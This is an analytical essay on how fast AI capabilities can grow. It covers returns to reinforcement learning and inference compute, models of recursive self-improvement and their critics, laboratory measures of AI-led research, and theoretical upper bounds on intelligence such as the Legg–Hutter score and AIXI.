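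The ceiling in this formula is hard to see in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law that has no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the observed range almost perfectly. In mathematics, their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute, which is six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. They were less reliable in programming and planning.

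In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated the returns from charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in the compute used for reasoning when answering questions raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

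These gains took little extra compute because developers had been using very little for reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for the main training on text. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the main training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further gains required much larger increases in total compute.

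Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this analysis but not the figure of 10,000, because the charts contain few data points and better training methods can change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scales, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases from four to two, so 10,000 would become 100.

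The compute forecast is less controversial. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast that the compute used for reinforcement learning could not keep growing tenfold every few months and would slow to the fourfold yearly growth of total training compute. That would not necessarily slow capability growth. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily since the first reasoning models appeared.

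### Old results get cheaper while records get dearer

Longer reasoning makes each use of a model more expensive, so higher benchmark scores may partly reflect higher spending. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined price records from April 2024 to November 2025 with data on the amount of text that models read and wrote during three benchmarks, covering difficult science questions, competition mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running a benchmark on the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

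The cost of setting a new record can rise even as the cost of repeating an old one falls. If the price per unit of reasoning falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much reasoning, a new record costs ten times as much as the last one. Suppose a record run costs $100 today. On these trends, next year's record would cost $300 to $1,800, and repeating today's would cost $10 to $20. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a 2024 version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Ord thought hiring a person to solve one would have cost less than $5.

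The estimates are rough, especially for programming, where the 90 percent confidence interval for the yearly fall in price runs from a factor of 0.7 (which would mean the price rose) to a factor of 32. Epoch AI also estimates that a fixed capability gets very roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall. Small models trained to imitate large ones do particularly well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

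Some of the progress may have come from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that offered the best score for their price, and found that performance on the science questions improved about half as fast when they held the price constant. Holding the price constant made much less difference in programming and mathematics, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer longer. These are correlations, but they suggest that someone with a fixed budget sees slower progress than the headlines report, at least on some kinds of work.

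### Linear or exponential?

Genewein and colleagues, who think capability could grow linearly, exponentially or at any pace in between, lean towards something faster than linear for the recent past, because models have been improving faster and reaching the top of many benchmarks. This is weak evidence on its own, since the scale decides whether a rise in scores counts as acceleration. The size of the gain from one quadrupling also depends on the measure:

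| What quadruples | Measure | Gain from one quadrupling |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Reducible prediction error | 7 percent lower, if α = 0.05 |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | AIME score, between 20 and 80 percent | about 9 points |
| Reasoning at the time of use | AIME score, between 20 and 80 percent | about 18 points |
| Training compute, while everything else improves too | 50 percent time horizon, 2019–2025 | about 3.4 times as long |

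The AIME figures come from Ord's estimates. If compute quadruples every year, they imply linear progress, and the Epoch index has also risen linearly. The time horizon has grown exponentially, so each quadrupling has added more hours than the one before, by a factor of 3.4. But each has also used four times as much compute as the one before, so even on this measure, the hours gained per unit of training compute fell slightly (3.4 / 4 = 0.85).

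Even the time horizon has grown more slowly than effective compute. Effective compute grew about 11-fold a year and the horizon 3.4-fold, so the horizon rose roughly as the square root of effective compute (ln 3.4 / ln 11.25 ≈ 0.5). That is about halfway between Genewein and colleagues' two cases. METR's faster trend since 2023, 6.9-fold a year, would raise the exponent from 0.5 to 0.8. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning grew from almost nothing in those years, so the higher exponent may not last once the compute used for them can grow no faster than total compute.

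## Could AI research done by AI keep the pace up or raise it?

Developers can't keep buying four times as much compute every year, and extra compute tends to bring smaller gains as the total grows. Better algorithms could make up the difference, but finding them takes good researchers, whose number can't quadruple every year either. AI systems might do the research instead. Each improvement would then give developers better AI researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner.

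The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. People now call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. Two researchers at METR (2026) found that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development with no people involved. In the loosest sense it is already happening, since developers use AI to write code for the next AI. The effect on the growth rate depends on how strong the feedback is.

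### When a loop speeds up

Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates how these two effects compete. Suppose one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

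Forethought measures this with a number called r, the returns to research: how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the programs around a model. To double software once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling also doubles the workforce. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in workers gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

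2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the exponent is zero, every doubling takes equally long, and growth is exponential. When r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days, which is within Forethought's rough guess of a month or two.

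| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Software after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 480 days | 8 to 16 times as good |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 98 days | 32 to 64 times as good |
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | about 4,600 times as good |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 14 days | infinite after 167 days |
| 2 | 0.71 | 7.5 days | infinite after 102 days |

Software won't become infinitely good, of course. The formula must fail at some point before those dates, but it doesn't tell us when.

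If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, which rules out runaway growth, but progress can still beat 300 percent a year for a while. With r at 0.7, the doubling time stays under six months until about 20 months after full automation, and by then software has become 128 times as good.

### Where the estimates of r come from

We can estimate r before AIs do the research, because human research also shows how fast software improves as effort grows. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is growth of about 300 percent a year. This figure is midway between an estimate of eight months for training language models and one of about four months for running them. The four-month estimate includes some gains from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins.

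Research effort is harder to measure. Epoch AI counted the researchers in a field, compared the growth in their number with the growth in efficiency, and produced most of the values of r that Forethought uses:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
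| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought calculated the last value, 4, itself by dividing two growth rates. The median class of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. But most programmers don't work on improving well-known algorithms, and Forethought warns against relying on this figure.

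Image recognition is the closest of these fields to modern AI, and its likely range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing down and speeding up. Forethought adjusts this upward for two reasons. Better prompting and other techniques applied after training multiply the gains from better training, and efficiency figures don't include the value of new abilities. Each could raise r by up to a factor of two. The best guess is then between 1 and 4, though the adjustments rest more on judgement than on measurement.

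All this evidence comes from a period when researchers' compute grew every year. If the stock of chips stopped growing, Forethought thinks r would be between 0.5 and 2. The dividing line, r = 1, is twice the low end of that range and half the high end, so the estimates give little reason to expect one outcome over the other.

### A million researchers waiting for chips

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If automation multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, researchers could be left waiting for compute to run their experiments.

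Suppose research output depends equally on labour and experiments, so that it grows as the square root of each. Doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware then raises output by only 41 percent, and r has to exceed 2 before progress speeds up. If labour and experiments can't replace each other at all, extra researchers soon add nothing. At the other extreme, extra researchers could compensate for limited hardware by choosing experiments better. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Whitfill and Wu, have tried to estimate how far labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

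Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. It also argues that researchers can learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Forethought adds that some research, such as work on prompts or the software around a model, doesn't need many chips.

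These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that past rates of improvement would continue. Larger computers let people invent algorithms that only work at larger scales, and each new scale may have made more easy discoveries available. If hardware stayed fixed, those discoveries would run out. A second model, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore treats compute for experiments as a separate input and holds it constant while AI labour grows.

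Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This may be an easy way to learn more. The managers' guesses could be wrong, but they would be better than assuming an answer.

### Why infinity is harder than it looks

Most economic models of the loop use an equation of this form:

dA/dt = k × A^p

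A is the ability of AI systems, or often just their efficiency, and p sets how strongly ability feeds back into progress. In the fully automated case above, p equals 2 − 1/r. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A becomes infinite at a point mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this abrupt switch comes from the choice of equation. If the power of A is replaced with A × log A, growth becomes doubly exponential. A then eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. Such an equation could describe a population of AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number.

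In continuous equations like these, the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow. It becomes much wider once the model accounts for AI development happening in rounds. A system has to design a successor, and someone has to train it, before the successor can start on the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*. If every round takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 rounds in a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the year's total gain is finite, however large.

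To reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop must complete infinitely many rounds before it. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one because the AI now thinks twice as fast, the third takes half a year, and so on. All the rounds together take four years:

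2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

But if the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no date by which all of them are finished. Ord proves that a singularity requires the rounds to shrink fast enough that their total length is finite, and also requires ability to eventually pass every finite level. Even a fixed gain in each round is enough when both conditions hold, but no gain is large enough if the rounds shrink too slowly.

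The time each improvement loop takes probably can't shrink to zero. Ord notes that some loops are very short, such as when an AI rewrites the software around itself in seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. A better method for the main training takes months to produce results, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

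Forethought had already considered training time, and argued that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. After a 30-fold gain, they could train a system in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making it more capable. They might be able to repeat this several times. Ord expects each kind of loop to reach a minimum length eventually, and Forethought doesn't claim that the process could continue forever.

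If rounds reach a minimum length and each still improves AI by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again at a new rate. Ord thinks an explosion might therefore begin at the human-driven pace, accelerate as machines shorten the rounds, continue at a much faster but steady percentage rate, and flatten as ability nears some ceiling. That steady rate depends on how long a round takes. For AI to grow fourfold a year, each round must improve it fourfold if rounds take a year, but only by about 12 percent if they take a month.

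So Ord's result is compatible with fast progress. If AI sped up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring what had been a decade of progress. A quantity that used to grow fourfold a year would then grow about a millionfold in one year.

He also shows that no finite record can settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens at levels of ability nobody has reached yet. If monthly growth in some measure rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, and kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would be finite on every date. Yet many people would conclude from the first three months that it was heading for infinity.

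The choice of measure matters less for this question than for most. Taking the logarithm of a score can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't make an infinite score finite. The choice still matters when two measures cover different things. For example, a time horizon could go to infinity because a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it was still poor at learning from a few examples.

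### Thorstad's case against a long explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues against the strong claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks the claim's proponents bear the burden of proof, because fast growth usually ends. For example, a well-known 1960 model fitted to historical data predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. United Nations projections show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

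His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. He also cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

But the estimates of r already include this difficulty, and the chip example shows high returns. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while an 18-fold rise in effort is just over four doublings. That makes r about 5, close to Forethought's figure for graphics chips. Rising difficulty stops a loop from accelerating only when it outpaces the growth in researchers. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of researchers, their number would have grown faster than the difficulty, but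 the time it takes to build factories would have held up the loop.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, and show how this could produce spurts of growth that stall when the parts AI helps less take up most of the cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient. These are good reasons to expect an acceleration to end, but a tenfold speed-up before then would still be remarkable.

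There is also a dispute about whether smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines. The philosopher David Chalmers thought they do, and pointed to Alan Turing, whose abilities were not so far above the average person's but who designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad answers that a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, says little about later rounds. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and the average person was small. Both answers seem right to me—

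and the first applies equally to r, which could fall as AI improves.

His last argument is that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. In chess, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used. Ord points out that the usual chess rating scale is logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The loop depends on how much more research a better AI system gets done, and neither chess ratings nor compute measures that.

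### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress, with today's mixture of people and AI doing the research, would accelerate if the numbers of people and chips stopped increasing. In their model, progress accelerates when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, the effect of better AI on research output, and the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability.

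For the first number, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. For the third, they use Epoch AI's work on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second number, how much each extra ECI point raises research productivity, is very uncertain, so they calculate how large it would have to be and get at least 15 percent. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that it has actually been about 9 percent.

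When r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. The 4.5 points gained from the last doubling make research only about 1.5 times as productive, so without more people or chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

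That conclusion is fragile. Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the threshold moves with them:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r, if research effort triples | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

If the other numbers stay the same, the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues would put today's loop almost exactly at the threshold, and the tenfold estimate would put it above the threshold. In their METR note, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

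The 9 percent could equally be too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about four with Claude Mythos Preview. If such gains built up over a 20-point rise in the best ECI score, which takes about a year and a half at the recent pace, they would amount to between 2 and 7 percent a point, and the loop would be two to nine times too weak. People may also misjudge their own productivity, and faster coding doesn't speed up a whole research project by the same factor.

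Another method uses spending to estimate how much one ECI point adds to research. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the effect is γ × s, where s is the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, and γ compares the value of better AI researchers with that of more of them. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Nobody outside the companies knows s. If s were a tenth, each point would add 1.5 to 3 percent to research, and the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong.

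Naam arrives at the same range, 5 to 10 times, in a sceptical essay that uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, though he still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But s may be changing quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1 percent. If a company spent its entire research budget on AI that does research, the same formula would give 15 to 30 percent a point, at or above the threshold. The feedback loop could therefore be weak today and still become strong once research is fully automated.

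Even a loop that can't sustain itself adds to growth. At 60 percent of the required strength, a 1 percent gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent, which would make AI already a major cause of its own progress. At a tenth to a fifth of the required strength, as Naam's range implies, the total is only 1.1 to 1.25 percent, and AI's contribution would be minor.

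Better AI also brings in more income, which pays for more chips to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues expect large effects from this feedback loop to take longer. Any acceleration might also be limited to optimising algorithms and other work whose results can be checked, while AI's usefulness elsewhere grows at the old pace.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work at the company has changed. Until 2023 people wrote the code themselves, then chatbots began supplying short snippets for them to copy, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from Favaro and Clark, by the second quarter of 2026 engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though nobody thinks progress became eight times as fast.

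Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by its own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the figure needs an outside check. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the pace that way, AI would have to do half of the work. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

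METR's November estimate is higher, with Anthropic's pace roughly doubling, but its wide range includes a factor of 1.35. If a quantity grows fourfold a year, doubling its pace would make it grow 16-fold a year. However, a faster pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because developers were also adding staff and chips.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. That direction matters a great deal, since in October OpenAI's agents still needed help to complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much closer to the case in which r alone determines whether progress speeds up.

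Developers already hold much of the data that would narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord would add the generation time to this list and suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report it, particularly for their main training and reinforcement learning.

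## Is there a greatest possible intelligence in theory?

Ord expects progress to level off as ability nears some ceiling, even with a fast feedback loop. A shortage of chips could create that ceiling, but intelligence itself might also have a limit, which more chips wouldn't raise. Mathematicians can study this second possibility by imagining machines with unlimited time and memory. Whether they find a limit depends on how they measure intelligence. The Legg–Hutter score has an upper bound, but another measure built from the same mathematics does not.

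### A score for doing well at everything

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed many informal definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

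To turn this into a single score, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results in every environment that a computer program can describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the Greek letter upsilon, π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment over its lifetime. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits almost always have high complexity. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight.

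Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its fifth value is 58. Legg and Hutter want their score to favour agents that say 10.

An agent's score in an environment, V, can't exceed 1, because Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, however long the agent runs. For example, an environment might give a reward of up to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on.

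The weights also add up to at most 1. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a computer for which no complete program is the beginning of another. Suppose someone writes a program for this computer by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance of getting one particular program of L bits is 2^(−L). Since no program is the beginning of another, a series of flips can start with at most one of them, so the chances for all programs add up to 1 or less. Each environment's weight comes from just one program, the shortest that describes it. Putting the two limits together gives:

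Υ(π) ≤ Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × 1 ≤ 1

The best possible score is actually below 1, because some environments pay nothing whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter set the maximum score of 1 by choosing to cap the rewards, much as an examiner chooses to mark out of 100, so that maximum is not a discovery about intelligence. Without the cap, scores could have been unlimited.

General ability matters far more to this score than excellence at one task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, playing it perfectly would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to the score. Legg and Hutter argue that a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher than Deep Blue, because it could learn easy patterns in many environments.

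### The agent that nobody can run

Hutter had already designed an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It first treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weight that environment has in the formula above. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it badly. It then works out which plan would bring the most reward on average over the remaining hypotheses, and takes the first step of that plan. It will try an unfamiliar action if what it learns is likely to increase its later rewards, so it needs no separate rule for exploring.

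AIXI has the best average performance across environments, but it doesn't do best in every one. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the 13th note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but saying yes to that note gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. No agent can do best in both this game and a version where saying yes to the 13th note is safe, if the two look identical until then.

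AIXI starts with no knowledge beyond its weights, so Genewein and colleagues compare it with a method of training AI models rather than with a finished model. They add that a specialised system may do better than AIXI on a narrow set of tasks.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in every case. To show that a program is the shortest one for its job, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and we can't always tell whether those still running will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another will finish. If such a tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code, then stops if the tester predicts that it will run forever and runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop. The tester would be wrong about this program, so no such tester can exist.

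As with the agent, a computer can only approximate the true score. This makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

Programs can approximate AIXI, and some will certainly improve with more computing power. But according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, concludes that machines can get closer and closer to AIXI's score but never reach it. That score is therefore an upper bound, but there is no most intelligent machine, because another machine could always come closer to it.

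### Every predictor has a blind spot

The weighted average also hides the fact that no machine can learn everything. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved this for programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. For any such program, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts from the digits before it. The program gets every digit wrong, yet the sequence is computable, because anyone who has the program can generate it. A similar construction leaves a predictor that gives probabilities doing little better than random guessing.

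Another program can predict this sequence perfectly by running the procedure that generates it. That program needn't be much more complex than the first one, but there is another sequence that it fails to predict.

A predictor must be more complex to learn every sequence up to a higher level of complexity, though simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts zero will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however irregular its beginning. But Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. This is because every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, so a much simpler predictor would fail on one of the sequences it was supposed to learn. Legg also proved that such predictors exist for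 every n, and that the simplest need only slightly more than n bits.

Legg gave his predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so faster computers wouldn't remove the blind spots. The result also applies to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarded.

### Perfect scores and endless ladders

A single fixed task often has a perfect score. Children can learn to play tic-tac-toe so well that no one can beat them, and nothing could play better. Checkers is much harder, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that they had solved it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) uses checkers as an example of a problem that allows no further improvement once someone has found the best solution.

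Chess also has a perfect strategy. A player could follow every line of play to the end and choose moves assuming the opponent always makes the best reply, but the calculation is far too large for any existing computer. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. He adds that it is easy to invent a game that even a computer made from all the matter we could ever reach couldn't play perfectly. Two perfect players can differ only in speed and in the information they have.

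Changing the scale can make progress towards perfect chess look explosive. Hutter imagines giving perfect play a score of 1 and replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I). Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score for perfect play becomes infinite. He finds the original scale more sensible, because a program that scores 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one. Chess has a ceiling on either scale, because no change of scale that keeps players in the same order can put one above perfect play.

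However, the world contains more than one game, and people who have mastered one task can move on to a harder one. Hutter considers it possible that the real world is rich without limit and that the intelligence scale has no upper bound.

One simple measure of intelligence, based on Legg's theorem, is the largest n for which a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. Such predictors exist for every n, so by this measure intelligence has no upper bound in theory, even for machines, as long as they can be as large as necessary.

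The Legg–Hutter score is bounded, even though it also covers an endless range of difficulty. Because the weights have a finite total, the share left for environments more complex than n bits shrinks towards zero as n grows. Agents can keep mastering more complex environments forever, but eventually their scores hardly rise. The table compares this score with the alternatives.

| What we measure | Upper bound in theory | Can a machine reach it? |
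|---|---|---|
| Skill at checkers | Perfect play | Yes |
| Skill at chess | Perfect play | With enough computing power |
| Legg–Hutter score | AIXI's score | No, but machines can come ever closer |
| Level of sequences learned | None | |

The level has a serious drawback as a measure. Legg showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough to state such claims has a limit, and nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular program's level is above it. For reasonable choices of axioms and computer, he put this limit at roughly 1,000. Much more powerful predictors exist, but mathematicians could not prove how powerful a given one is. Developers of very general systems would have to rely on experiments, and no finite experiment can check every sequence.

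Differences near the top of a bounded score may still matter. Hutter points out that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide who survives or gains power, as a split second can decide a race.

### Whose ceiling is it?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the *reference machine* that runs the programs. An environment that takes a few bits to describe on one machine may take many more on another. The difference is at most the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other, which Legg and Hutter consider small for reasonable machines. But each bit of difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, so a 100-bit simulation program could change the weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

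This matters little for prediction in the long run. A predictor sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so it can recover from bad initial assumptions. But an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. If its reference machine implies that opening a certain door is probably fatal, the agent will never open the door and never find the reward behind it.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), co-written by AIXI's inventor, points out that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if it uses the same reference machine as the score. The paper concludes that this "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI".

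The upper bound holds for every reference machine, because the weights always add up to at most 1. But changing the machine can change which agent is best and how two real agents rank. Genewein and colleagues mention choosing a different reference machine to make the score more relevant to our world, but that would build more assumptions about our world into the measure.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for how the environments are weighted. Giving up those weights wouldn't necessarily remove the upper bound, because any other set of weights with a finite total would also produce one, as long as rewards stayed capped.

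In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) seeks an upper bound on intelligence that doesn't depend on an arbitrary reference machine. He objects to treating software as a mind separate from its hardware, because what a program does depends on the machine that runs it. In his theory, a system's physical form determines its vocabulary, the set of facts about the world it can distinguish. The system then learns rules from examples of correct behaviour.

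AIXI favours the simplest rule that fits the examples, while Bennett favours the weakest, which is the one that rules out the least. Suppose 2, 4 and 6 follow the rule and 3 and 5 don't. "Even numbers" and "even numbers below ten" both fit, but the first is weaker. In his theory, a system reaches the upper bound of intelligence if it has the best vocabulary for its task and always chooses the weakest correct rule. Real systems can't reach this bound in practice, because their vocabularies are finite and very large ones can make learning intractable.

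Bennett avoids the reference machine but has to assume that all tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would imply that the environment favours some goals over others. But some tasks come up far more often than others, for people and for machines. He also predicts that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than others have theorised. The bound alone doesn't support this prediction, because it doesn't establish how far above human ability the limit lies.

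### Problems that stay out of reach

Some limits apply to every machine, however we measure intelligence. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that no machine can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Fox reasons that any thinking machine is a physical object, so as far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs its behaviour. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. So nothing in the physical world can compute more than a Turing machine can.

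This conclusion, the physical Church–Turing thesis, isn't a theorem, and new physics could overturn it. Yampolskiy suggests that other kinds of computing, such as quantum computing or some undiscovered "hypercomputation", might avoid the limits. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster, such as factoring large numbers, but by Fox's argument they can't solve undecidable ones, and no one has built a hypercomputer.

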